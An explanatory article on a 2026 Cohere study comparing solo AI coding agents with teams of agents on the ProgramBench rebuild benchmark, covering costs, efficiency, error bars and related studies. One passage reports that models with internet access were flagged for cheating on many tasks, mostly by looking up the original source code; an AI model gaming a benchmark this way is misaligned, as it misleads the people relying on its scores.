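# Cohere's study of teams of AI coding agents

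## What Cohere set out to test

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found that a team of AI coding agents scores higher than a single agent on a hard programming benchmark but costs three to seven times as much. The extra spending was most cost-effective when the lead agent used its helpers only to investigate the task, then wrote and checked the program itself. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in every role, this arrangement matched the score of a team whose helpers worked on every stage, at half the cost.

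A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works on software by itself. An ordinary program called the harness runs each command the model writes and returns the output. The model reads the output, then edits a file or runs another command, and repeats this until it ends the task. In a team, a lead agent receives the whole task, gives subtasks to worker agents, and combines their results. Each worker sees only its own subtask. A solo agent does the whole task without workers.

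AI companies charge for this work by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. Output includes the reasoning the model writes before acting. Agents accumulate input quickly because the model rereads the whole conversation, including commands and their results, at every step. Providers discount text that the model has read recently, and for OpenAI's models in the study, the discounted rate is a tenth of the normal one. Inference-time compute is the computing used to run a model rather than train it, and Samway and colleagues measure it in dollars.

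Cohere's *Research Papers* page dates the study 12 October 2026. Keenan Samway and Daniel D'souza share first authorship, and their co-authors are Omar Darwiche Domingues, Marzieh Fadaee, Tan Yi-Chern and Nouha Dziri. All six did the work at Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, or at its research arm, Cohere Labs. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but none from Cohere.

Cohere's *North Mini Code* introduces a small open model for coding agents, built to run on modest hardware. A week before the study came out, the company unveiled North 2, a new version of its platform for running agents inside large organisations. Riley (2026) reported in *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration* that administrators can track how many tokens each user and agent consumes and cap usage across the company, and that customers can bring models from other companies.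 A result in favour of cheap models working under an expensive one suits a company with these products. However, the experiments didn't include any Cohere models, so the results can't make one look better.

### Three ways to spend more on one task

A user who wants a better result can pay for longer reasoning, several independent attempts, or a team of agents that divide the work.

Longer reasoning is the easiest to add, because providers offer it as a setting, usually called "effort". On SWE-rebench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly twice as many tasks in its high-effort mode as in its standard one. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, Opus 5 did slightly worse on two benchmarks at its maximum effort than one setting lower, although the maximum cost more. A long run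 also fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

With independent attempts, the same model starts afresh several times, and the user keeps the best result. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists Claude Opus 4.6 as solving 52.9% of tasks in an average attempt and 70.8% at least once in five. GPT-5.2 gained much less, rising from 51.7% to 58.3%. Five attempts cost roughly five times as much as one, and users benefit from the higher rate only if they can tell which attempt succeeded.

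Both of these leave one agent with the whole task. Dividing the task lets several agents look at different parts at the same time, each starting with an empty context window. AI companies already sell teams of agents. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) recommends them for complex tasks that split well, promising faster completion and "higher intelligence", and ChatGPT's "ultra" setting works this way. But workers in a team may repeat each other's work or make conflicting edits, and the lead has to use tokens to read every report.

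Samway and colleagues treat the design of a team as a budgeting problem. Someone who starts with a solo agent can spend the next dollar on a better lead, on better or more workers, or on one stage of the job (planning, coding or checking). They looked for the choice with the highest efficiency, which they define as the gain in score per added dollar. They compare every choice with one agent making one attempt, with the GPT-5.6 models at medium effort. The results therefore show how to spend money within a team, but they don't show whether spending the same money on longer reasoning or repeated attempts would have raised the score more.

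### ProgramBench

Most of the experiments use a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing their code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues at Meta, Stanford and Harvard introduced it in *ProgramBench* in May 2026. They took 200 open-source programs, compiled each one into an executable (the form a computer runs, which people cannot easily read), and removed the source code and tests, leaving only the executable and its user documentation.

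The programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg (a video and audio converter), the SQLite database and the interpreter for the PHP programming language. They have between 212 and 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. *SpecFirst* (2026), a paper that uses the same benchmark, counts 28 of the tasks as easy, 143 as medium and 29 as hard.

Yang and colleagues had an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the tests. The agent explored each original program and its source code, tried many inputs and turned the behaviour it observed into tests. The researchers threw out any test that the original program did not pass every time, and any that a dummy program could pass. That left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests exercised about 80% of the lines of code on average, more than the developers' own test suites did.

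Yang and colleagues suggested using the benchmark to test teams of agents, but they ran only single agents, partly because teams had not consistently beaten a well-tuned single agent on SWE-bench, an older benchmark of bug fixes. Each run could last up to six hours and 1,000 steps, but the agents left much of this allowance unused. In 98.1% of runs, the agent submitted its work before reaching either limit, and GPT-5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands. Higher limits would not have helped such an agent, so anyone who wants to put more computing into the task needs another way to do it.

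A higher cost also doesn't guarantee a better program. In those first tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per task and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $3.81, yet Opus 4.7 came close to a full rebuild almost twice as often. Because these are different models, the comparison provides little evidence of how more spending would affect either one.

### One task, from the agent's side

One of the 200 programs is jq, a small tool that picks values out of files in JSON, a common data format. An agent given this task starts with the jq executable and its documentation in an otherwise fresh workspace with no internet connection. It is told to write original code that produces an executable with identical behaviour.

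The agent may run jq as often as it likes, with any input, but it may not take the executable apart with analysis tools, look for the original source code, or submit a wrapper that calls the real jq. Samway and colleagues warn in the instructions that an automated judge will disqualify such shortcuts. In an earlier experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, and their judges flagged between 20% and 36% of the three stronger models' tasks for cheating, mostly for looking up the source code.

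A sensible agent starts by experimenting with the program. It might give jq a three-line file, request one field and note the exact spacing of the output. Then it might damage the file on purpose and record the error message and the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. The documentation lists the available options, but often only a trial run shows what an option does in an odd case. Testing a large program this way could go on almost indefinitely, and the work is easy to divide because one worker can study the error messages while another studies the output formats.

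Next the agent writes its own version in any programming language. It must supply a script that builds the program on a fresh machine, and if that script fails, the whole task fails. Once the agent has saved its work and stopped, the hidden tests run the new program on their own inputs and compare its printed output, exit codes and changes to files with those of the original.

### What the score measures

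Yang and colleagues report two measures. Their main one counts a program as resolved only if it passes every hidden test and the judges find no cheating. The other gives partial credit equal to the percentage of tests the program passes.

Samway and colleagues give each program partial credit, as a "reward" between 0 and 1, and average the rewards over all 200 programs. One point means 0.01. Every program counts equally in the average, whether it has 224 tests or 14,645.

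The reward measures the share of tests passed, so a reward of 0.60 could come from 200 programs that each fail two tests in five, with no complete rebuild among them. Yang and colleagues warn that this share is an unreliable guide to the share of functions that work, and that a single failure can point to a basic flaw. They consider partial credit meaningful only for comparing models. The Cohere study uses it for that purpose, so the choice is reasonable, but a gain of five points does not necessarily mean ten more finished programs out of 200.

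Even a perfect score would not fully prove that a rebuilt program behaves like the original, because the tests cover a finite set of inputs. They also ignore speed and memory use, so a rebuilt program could pass them all and still run far more slowly than the original.

In the benchmark's first tests, none of nine models resolved a single program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Within a week, GPT-5.5 had the first complete success, which Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. It passed every test for one program at each of two high effort settings, once with a rebuild in C and once with one in Python. In the October study, the highest average reward was 0.636, from a team with Sol in every role and workers that only planned. Sol belongs to the GPT-5.6 generation, and OpenAI already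 has newer models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* entry, in a database of AI evaluations, lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning scores can still rise.

### Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three tiers. Sol is the strongest and most expensive, Terra is in the middle, and Luna is the weakest and cheapest. Samway and colleagues calculated every cost from the following prices, in dollars per million tokens.

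| Model | Input | Output | Recently read input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $12.00 | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |

An agent that reads 30,000 tokens at the full rate and writes 5,000 costs 22 cents with Sol, 12 cents with Terra and 1.2 cents with Luna. One Sol agent therefore costs as much as about eighteen Luna agents that each do the same amount of work. This price gap is why a mixed team, with a strong lead and cheap workers, is worth trying. If OpenAI changed its prices, the savings would change even if the agents behaved the same way.

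OpenAI's test results gave some reason to expect that a cheap model could do the investigating. The company, which sells both models, reports that Luna scored 84.04% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, at a cost of $1.33. The older GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% for $33.27. But searching the web is a different job from probing an unfamiliar program, and the Cohere team ran Luna at medium effort, while OpenAI used a very high setting.

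The family is no longer OpenAI's newest. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI describes that model as the state of the art in software engineering, among other fields. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard also includes two direct successors to Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol still ranks first there at a very high effort setting, half a point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. At medium effort, GPT-6.1 Sol comes within about three points of GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly a quarter of the cost.

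## How the teams were built, run and scored

Samway and colleagues wrote a small harness so they could change one part of a team at a time. They based its design on mini-SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues used to run single agents on ProgramBench. Yang and colleagues chose mini-SWE-agent partly because it has so few features that differences in score mostly reflect the models. Every agent in the Cohere harness works through a command line. The lead also has a tool called `delegate_agent`, which starts a worker or gives an existing worker more to do. Leads that keep working while their workers run have two more tools, one for checking on the workers and one for waiting until a worker finishes.

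### One run, step by step

In the jq example, Sol fills every role, and the lead may use workers only for planning. The harness starts the lead's conversation with the ProgramBench instructions. The lead skims the documentation and works out what it needs to know about jq. It then calls `delegate_agent` and writes an assignment in ordinary English, such as finding out what jq prints and which exit code it returns for each kind of damaged JSON.

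The harness opens a new conversation for the worker, containing only a short standing instruction and the assignment, without anything else the lead has read or written. Under the standing instruction, the worker should keep to its assignment, avoid conflicts with other agents, and report what it found, changed and checked, without assuming that the lead already has that information. The benchmark's own instructions go only to the lead, so the rule against taking jq apart reaches a worker only if the lead passes it on.

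The lead and the workers share one sandbox, a sealed-off computer with a single set of files. Each worker can run jq, read files that others wrote and save its own. The finished program has to go in the same location as the original jq, so an agent that builds a trial version there overwrites the original, and all the agents then have to use a spare copy in another folder.

When the worker finishes, the harness passes its last message to the lead, along with an identifier such as agent_1. The worker's commands and their output stay in its own conversation, so the lead doesn't have to read them, but it also misses any detail that the worker left out of its report. To ask for more, the lead calls the tool again with the identifier, and the worker resumes its conversation with the new assignment added at the end. Sol leads did this mostly in three-stage teams, where 38% to 48% of assignments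 went to a worker that had already done another assignment on the task.

In this example the lead can start several workers at once and have them run in parallel, but it waits for them to finish. In other teams the lead keeps working while its workers run.

The lead also decides how many workers to use, up to a limit of five, which the harness enforces. Resuming a worker doesn't count towards the limit. On average, all-Sol planning teams used about 3.5 workers, coding teams about 2, checking teams 3, and three-stage teams between 4.5 and 5. To test whether the limit hurt their performance, Samway and colleagues raised it to twenty in ten settings. Reward changed by at most 1.6 points in either direction, while cost rose by 5% to 17% in seven of the ten.

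Once the reports are in, the lead writes its version of jq, tests it and saves the code. Across the 200 tasks, this kind of team averaged 71 tool calls, compared with 22 for a solo agent following the same procedure. The workers generated about half of the team's tokens.

Codex, OpenAI's coding product, organises teams in nearly the same way. Its workers each have their own conversation, share the lead's files, report back, and may then receive more work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) used Codex to run GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench and is the closest outside check on the Cohere results. It allowed up to twenty workers at a time and ran Sol at a much higher effort setting than the medium setting Cohere used, so the two studies' scores and costs aren't directly comparable.

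### Minimal and guided prompting

Samway and colleagues gave their agents either very little advice on how to proceed or a full written procedure. Under minimal prompting, a solo agent receives only the benchmark's instructions, which recommend reading the documentation and trying out the program before writing code. A lead is also told that it heads a team of engineers, that it should give its workers separate tasks that won't conflict, and how its delegation tool behaves. It decides for itself when to delegate and what.

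Guided prompting adds a procedure in three phases. The agent first investigates the program's features, odd cases and failures, and turns its findings into a prioritized plan. Next it writes the code in coherent pieces, covering the main behaviour before minor details. Finally it tries to break its own program. It should confirm any suspected fault by reproducing it, and finish by running its tests from a clean start.

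This procedure helps even an agent that works alone. It raised the solo Sol agent's reward from 0.521 to 0.577 and its cost from $0.24 to $0.38 per task. Comparing a guided team with a minimally prompted solo agent would mix the effect of teamwork with the effect of better instructions, so Samway and colleagues compare each team with a solo agent under the same kind of prompting.

The guided teams all follow the three phases, but their prompts differ in where the lead may use workers. In a planning team, the lead divides the open questions among its workers and starts them all before waiting for any. Each assignment should state the questions to answer, what the lead already knows, where the other workers' areas begin, and what evidence to bring back. The workers investigate but do not edit files. The lead collects every report, treats it as "evidence, not authority", and settles any contradictions.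 It then writes a single plan and works alone from that point on.

The lead of a coding team investigates and plans by itself. It decides how the parts of the program will fit together before assigning them, because workers who had to guess might produce parts that don't match. Each worker then gets files that only it may change, a description of the behaviour to reproduce, and tests to run. The lead keeps responsibility for the code that connects the parts. It must inspect what the workers actually changed, because a part that passes its own tests can still fail inside the whole program. The lead also does the final checking alone.

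In a checking team, the lead plans and writes the complete program before calling on the workers. Each worker then looks for faults in a different area, such as error handling or the way components interact, and reports the exact steps that expose each one. The lead reproduces each fault, and only the lead may make fixes.

A three-stage team combines these procedures, and its lead should preferably have each worker check code it didn't write. The lead may also hand out small, well-defined repairs. The paper gives the exact wording of the guided team prompts only for leads that keep working while their workers run, not for leads that wait.

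These restrictions are only instructions, so the lead still decides how much to spend. Planning teams therefore use more workers and cost more than coding teams, in addition to delegating at a different stage. Because of this difference in cost, Samway and colleagues needed a measure that takes cost into account.

### Choosing a team under a budget

Samway and colleagues describe a team by four choices, written as the configuration c = (s, w, n, ℓ). Here s is the stage at which the lead delegates (planning, coding, checking or all three), w is the worker model, n is the number of workers and ℓ is the lead model. R(c) is the team's average reward on the benchmark, and C(c) is its total cost. For a user with a budget of B dollars, the best team is the solution to this problem:

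maximise R(c) subject to C(c) ≤ B

With $100 for all 200 tasks, or $0.50 a task, a user could afford the guided solo Sol agent at $0.38 a task but not the all-Sol planning team at $1.12. With $250, the user could afford either, and the planning team would be the better choice because it scores higher.

Solving the problem for every possible budget gives the Pareto frontier, the set of teams that no other team dominates. One team dominates another if it scores at least as high, costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The all-Sol planning team, which scores 0.634 at $1.12 a task, dominates the three-stage team, which scores 0.631 at $2.29. The difference in reward is too small to mean much, but the planning team costs less than half as much. It doesn't dominate the guided solo agent, which scores lower but costs less.

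Finding the true frontier would require testing every combination. Three lead models, three worker models, four choices of stage and team sizes from one to sixteen already give 576 configurations. One pass through the benchmark with the all-Sol planning team cost about $224.

Samway and colleagues instead varied one choice at a time. They first compared stages using all-Sol teams, then changed the models, and then the number of workers, building each experiment on the most efficient choice so far. This search can miss a good team when the choices depend on one another. For example, the best stage for Sol workers might be a poor one for Luna workers, so the researchers repeated the comparison of stages with Luna. But they never tried Terra workers under a Sol lead, or a team with Luna planners and Sol checkers. They describe their best teams as "empirical operating points rather than guaranteed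 optima".

They also did not give the teams equal budgets. Each agent or team stopped when it considered the task finished, however much it had spent. Lyu and colleagues compared scores at equal cost by saving a copy of the workspace every five minutes and running the hidden tests on every copy. They could then look up the score that a team or a single agent had reached by the time it had spent, say, $3. This is closer to the budget problem that Samway and colleagues defined, but it puts teams at a disadvantage when the budget is small, because a team may spend several dollars before it has a program that runs.

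### Efficiency, and when it breaks down

The formula for efficiency, the reward that a team gains per added dollar, is:

efficiency = (R_c − R_solo) / (C_c − C_solo)

R_c and C_c are the team's reward and total cost, and R_solo and C_solo are those of the solo agent with the same kind of prompting. For the all-Sol planning team whose lead waits for its workers, the gain is 0.634 − 0.577 = 0.057, or 5.7 points. The added cost is $1.12 − $0.38 = $0.74 a task, or $148 for 200 tasks. The team therefore gains about 3.8 points per $100.

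This figure depends on the size of the benchmark. If ProgramBench had 100 tasks and nothing else changed, the added cost would halve and the efficiency would double. The figure also depends on which solo agent is the baseline. Against the minimally prompted one, the same planning team would reach about 6.4 points per $100.

The ratio becomes unstable when a team costs almost the same as the solo agent. That happened when Samway and colleagues gave the Sol lead Luna workers for planning:

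| Workers under a Sol lead, planning only | Gain in reward | Added cost, 200 tasks | Points per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, lead waits | 5.7 points | $148 | 3.8 |
| Luna, lead waits | 2.4 points | about $4 | 51.0 |
| Luna, lead keeps working | 2.8 points | about $24 | about 12 |

When the lead waits, the team with Luna workers costs $0.40 a task, against $0.38 for the solo agent. Samway and colleagues report an efficiency of 51.0 from the unrounded costs, while the rounded difference of two cents a task gives 60. One cent more per task would lower that 60 to about 40, and one cent less would raise it to about 120. Letting the lead keep working cuts the efficiency to about 12, even though the team scores slightly higher. The paper's claim that a dollar spent on Luna planners buys about 13 times as much reward as a dollar spent on Sol planners comes from dividing 51.0 by 3.8, so it is just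 as sensitive to small changes in cost.

The efficiency ratio is undefined when a team adds no cost. A Terra lead with Luna planners scored 2.5 points higher than the guided solo Terra agent, and both cost $0.16 a task to the nearest cent. Samway and colleagues calculate efficiency only when a team costs more than the solo agent. If a team scores higher without costing more, they record that it dominates the solo agent.

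Health economists have had similar trouble with the ratio they use to judge new treatments, the extra cost per unit of extra health. According to *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events*, such ratios can be skewed or even infinite, and attention has shifted to incremental net benefit. This is the extra health multiplied by the amount a buyer would pay per unit, minus the extra cost.

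The same calculation works for coding teams. Suppose a user would pay $30 for each extra point of reward across the 200 tasks. With a lead that waits, Sol planners are then worth $23 more than they cost (5.7 × $30 − $148), and Luna planners about $68 more. At $60 a point, Sol planners are ahead, at $194 to Luna's $140 or so. The two are equal at roughly $44 a point. A change of one cent per task moves any of these results by only $2. The user has to put a price on a point, though, and it is hard to say what passing one more test in every hundred is worth when the program still fails many others.

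### Runs and error bars

An agent's performance on the same task can vary between runs, so Samway and colleagues ran most GPT-5.6 configurations three times on all 200 tasks and averaged the results. They ran most other settings once, including those with Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They also ran some GPT-5.6 experiments only once, including the teams with a fixed number of workers and those with the higher limit of twenty.

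The error bars on the comparisons are paired 95% intervals over tasks. For each task, the researchers subtract the solo agent's reward from the team's. They then average the 200 differences and calculate the interval from their spread, since a wider spread makes the average less certain.

Pairing results by task matters because some programs are far harder to rebuild than others. A Sol team's average reward has a 95% interval of about ±3 points, mostly because of this variation in difficulty. Treating the planning team and the guided solo agent as if they had worked on unrelated tasks would give the 5.7-point gain an interval of about ±4.5 points. Subtracting scores task by task removes much of the shared variation. In one comparison of two versions of the all-Sol three-stage team, the paired interval was only ±1.2 points.

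*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses an exam to explain the idea. A ten-point gap between two models is stronger evidence that one is better if both answered the same questions. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which Samway and colleagues cite, recommends that researchers report differences on the same questions, with their standard errors, whenever they compare models.

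Even a paired comparison needs enough tasks to detect a small gain. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, compared teams with single agents on 50 web applications. It ran each set-up once and also limited teams to five workers at a time. A team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents scored 3.4 points higher than a single agent, but the interval ran from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3. A gain of that size could easily be due to chance on 50 tasks, while 200 tasks and three runs would probably be enough to detect it.

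Results on a single task vary a lot between runs. When Samway and colleagues repeated a GPT-5.6 configuration, its reward on a given task changed by 0.06 to 0.11 on average, depending on the configuration. Lyu and colleagues found similar variation with Codex, where two runs of one set-up differed by about 7 points per task. On 10 of their 30 tasks, repeating the comparison changed whether the team or the single agent came out ahead. One example of a team beating a single agent on one program is therefore very weak evidence that teams do better.

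The averages vary much less, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 200 tasks. Across three runs of the whole benchmark, the standard deviation of the average reward was at most 0.014 for all 56 configurations, and 0.005 or less for at least half of them. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, as *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark study that also tested GPT-5.6 models three times, points out. If the results are normally distributed, the true value could be from half to six times the estimate. The figure for any one configuration is therefore unreliable, but the 56 small figures together are good evidence that the averages are stable.

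Results from settings with only one run are less certain. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 bug fixes. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and they warn that an improvement of 2 or 3 points in a single run may be noise. Their tasks were pass or fail, which makes scores vary more than ProgramBench's partial credit does. In the Cohere study, runs of the same GPT-5.6 configuration differed by at most 2.5 points, though three runs tend to show a smaller range than ten.

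A paired interval captures most of this noise even with one run, because luck on individual tasks widens the spread of the differences. It misses anything that shifts a whole run at once, such as a change in the provider's service that day. The interval matters most for small differences between single runs. Samway and colleagues ran a Sol lead with sixteen Luna planners once, and it came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Other teams with a Sol lead and Luna workers had standard deviations of up to 0.7 points between runs. If this team varies as much, the true gap could be close to zero or nearly 3 points, but the cost saving is far too large to be due to chance in one run.

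## One agent against a team of the same model

In their first experiment, Samway and colleagues ran Sol alone and in teams with Sol in every role. The lead agent waited for its workers in the blocking teams and kept working in the asynchronous ones. Every team scored higher than the solo agent with the same kind of prompting, and cost roughly four to seven times as much.

| Sol set-up | Reward | Cost per task | Tool calls per task |
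|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompting, solo | 0.521 | $0.24 | 19 |
| Minimal prompting, asynchronous team | 0.559 | $0.91 | 84 |
| Minimal prompting, blocking team | 0.618 | $1.28 | 96 |
| Guided prompting, solo | 0.577 | $0.38 | 22 |
| Guided prompting, asynchronous three-stage team | 0.632 | $2.55 | 140 |
| Guided prompting, blocking three-stage team | 0.631 | $2.29 | 118 |

With minimal prompting, the asynchronous team gained 3.8 points over the solo agent and the blocking team gained 9.7. The asynchronous team gained less mainly because its lead agent often finished before its workers had reported. With guided prompting, both three-stage teams gained about 5.5 points. All these gains are well above the variation between runs.

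The teams cost more because they made four to six times as many tool calls as the solo agents. Each call cost between one and two cents in all six set-ups. Workers generated about two thirds of the tokens in the blocking teams and about half in the asynchronous ones.

Guided prompting raised the blocking team's reward by only 1.3 points, from 0.618 to 0.631, and added $1.01 to the cost of each task. A blocking lead that decided for itself when to delegate did almost as well at a little over half the cost.

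### Terra and Luna

The two cheaper models also did better in teams.

| Set-up | Terra reward | Terra cost | Luna reward | Luna cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, solo | 0.452 | $0.13 | 0.347 | $0.01 |
| Minimal, asynchronous team | 0.484 | $0.33 | 0.390 | $0.03 |
| Minimal, blocking team | 0.486 | $0.39 | 0.391 | $0.03 |
| Guided, solo | 0.471 | $0.16 | 0.374 | $0.01 |
| Guided, asynchronous three-stage team | 0.545 | $1.08 | 0.402 | $0.07 |
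| Guided, blocking three-stage team | 0.536 | $0.94 | 0.404 | $0.06 |

Terra gained most from the three-stage teams, at 6.5 to 7.4 points, while Luna gained more with minimal prompting. But the best Terra team in the table scores 0.545 and costs $1.08 a task, while a single Sol agent with the written procedure scores 0.577 for $0.38. If one Terra agent isn't good enough and Sol is available, switching to Sol is a better first step than adding more agents.

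Luna teams are easier to justify, because even the most expensive one costs about half as much as the cheapest solo Terra agent. They could suit a user with only a few cents to spend on each task. Sol is the most interesting case for teams, because a user who needs better results than a single Sol agent can deliver has no better model to switch to within the GPT-5.6 family.

### The written procedure alone

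For Sol, the guided procedure raised the solo agent's reward by 5.6 points and its cost by $0.14 a task, or $28 across the benchmark. By the study's measure of efficiency, that is about 20 points per $100. Samway and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated from the paper's tables.

No all-Sol team comes close to 20. The blocking planning team reaches 3.8, and the blocking team with minimal prompting reaches about 4.7 compared with its own solo agent. Rounding has little effect on the figure of 20, since a cent more or less per task would only move it to about 19 or 22.

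With the procedure, the solo agent made three more tool calls, an increase of about a sixth, but its cost rose by more than half, so it read or wrote more per step. It also beat the minimally prompted asynchronous team by 1.8 points at less than half the cost.

A solo agent can get much of a team's apparent gain by using the procedure. The blocking team with minimal prompting gained 9.7 points over a bare solo agent for an extra $1.04 a task. A solo agent with the procedure gets 5.6 of those points for $0.14. The remaining 4.1 points cost another $0.90 a task, an efficiency of about 2.3. A user who goes straight from a bare solo agent to a team would probably credit the team with gains that better instructions could have delivered.

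The procedure helped the other models less. Terra gained 1.9 points and Luna 2.7, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower with it in a single run. The procedure's advice to investigate before coding also suits ProgramBench unusually well, because the agent starts with little knowledge of the program. It might help less on a task that comes with a full specification.

### Easy programs gain the most

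Samway and colleagues also compared asynchronous teams with solo agents separately on easy, medium and hard tasks. Across the models, the gains generally shrank as the programs got harder. Coding teams were the exception, and usually did worst on the easy tasks.

This is surprising, since a large program such as FFmpeg seems to offer far more work to share than a small command-line tool. One possible explanation, which Samway and colleagues did not test, is that a lead can act on nearly everything its workers discover about a small program, while a handful of reports cover only a fraction of a large one.

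The trend is also less certain than the overall gains because only 28 tasks were easy and 29 were hard. If results varied as much within each group as across all 200 tasks, a confidence interval for either group would be more than two and a half times as wide as one for the full set.

### What one agent could do with the team's budget

The main objection to this experiment is that some or all of the teams' gain could come from their larger budget rather than the division of work. For the price of one blocking three-stage team, a user could run the guided solo agent six times or pay for longer reasoning.

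Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a rule for such comparisons. A team gets credit for a gain only if it beats agents that work without communicating and use at least as many resources. If non-communicating agents do as well or better with no more resources than the team, that is evidence against the team. Any other result is inconclusive. Most of the Cohere comparisons are inconclusive under this rule because the solo agents scored lower but also cost less. The asynchronous team with minimal prompting fails the test because the guided solo agent beat it for less money.

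The choice of baseline has changed the result in other research. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies of agent teams and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared once the single agent got several attempts. One of the audited studies tested debates, in which five agents answer a question and then discuss it. Debate raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 71.5%, but a majority vote among the agents' answers before discussion gave 74.7%.

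Users can't take a majority vote among rebuilt programs, but they could make several attempts and keep the best one. The Cohere data allow a rough estimate of how much this would help. For any two scores a and b:

best of a and b = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The better of two attempts beats their average by half the difference between them. Two runs of the guided solo Sol agent on the same task differed by 6.6 points on average, so keeping the better one would raise its reward by 3.3 points, to 0.610, for $0.76 a task. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best of three attempts would reach about 0.63 for $1.14, and the best of six would reach about 0.65 for $2.28. The blocking three-stage team scores 0.631 for $2.29, and the blocking planning team scores 0.634 for $1.12.

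These estimates are upper limits, because they assume the user always picks the best attempt. A user who picked at random would still average 0.577. Someone with access to the original program could do better by running every version on the same inputs and keeping the one that matches the original most often, but that testing costs money and the user would sometimes still pick the wrong version. The estimates for three and six attempts would also be too high if most of the variation came from occasional runs that fail badly. Solo agents with the same budget might therefore match the Sol teams or fall about five points short.

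Dividing the work may also have some value of its own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion can't add information when all the agents start with the same evidence, but the proof excludes agents that receive feedback from outside tools. Workers on ProgramBench get such feedback every time they run the original program. A lead can send them to investigate different features, whereas independent solo agents would probably spend much of their effort rediscovering the same basic behaviour. Researchers would have to run the solo agents with the larger budget to find out how much this matters.

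### Teams against higher effort on web applications

Three days before the Cohere study came out, on 9 October 2026, Vals AI published a test that included one of the missing alternatives, higher reasoning effort. It used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, a successor to the Sol model in the Cohere study. Each model worked alone and in a team, at medium and maximum effort.

The agents built 50 complete web applications from written product descriptions in a benchmark called Vibe Code Bench. Other AI agents then tested each application by clicking through its functions in a browser. The score is the share of tests an application passed, averaged over the 50 applications. Both leads received the same short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, then combine and check the results. This instruction is closer to Cohere's minimal prompting than to its guided prompting.

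| Model and effort | Set-up | Score | Cost per application | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Solo | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Solo | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Solo | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 27 min |
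| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Solo | 89.8% | $23.77 | 75 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174 min |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the solo agents, and only one of the four score differences was statistically significant. At medium effort, the GPT-6 Sol team scored 7.3 points higher than the solo agent (95% interval: 2.3 to 12.4). If teams made no difference, a gap this large would appear about once in 200 such tests, so the result remains significant after allowing for Vals AI's four comparisons. At maximum effort, the team's gain was 1.4 points (95% interval: -1.7 to 4.5). The Opus team scored 0.3 points lower than the solo agent at medium effort (95% interval: -3.2 to 2.5), and its 3.4-point gain at maximum effort could also be due to chance.

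Most of the extra money was spent on rereading, because each worker repeatedly processes the product description and its own work so far. In a typical Opus team at maximum effort, the workers reread 224 million tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the solo agent.

The two leads also organised the work differently. GPT-6 Sol divided the application among parallel workers within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus usually began by writing down how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. This helps explain why Opus teams were slower than solo Opus agents.

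For GPT-6 Sol, moving the solo agent from medium to maximum effort added 11.4 points for an extra $3.60 per application, or 3.2 points per dollar. Adding a team at medium effort gained less, 7.3 points, but cost only an extra $1.85, or 3.9 points per dollar. Vals AI didn't run the effort settings in between, but on a straight line between the two solo results, an agent that spent as much as the medium-effort team would score about 83.5%. The team scored 84.9%, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 50 applications. This estimate suggests that teams and longer reasoning improved the score by about the same amount per dollar.

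A solo Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, which was better and cheaper than GPT-6 Sol at maximum effort, alone or in a team. However, the two models ran in different harnesses. *Agenten-Teams* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Vals AI lists this as a limitation, along with its use of a single benchmark. Opus had little room to improve, since its solo agents already passed about nine tests in ten.

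### Whether capable models outgrow collaboration

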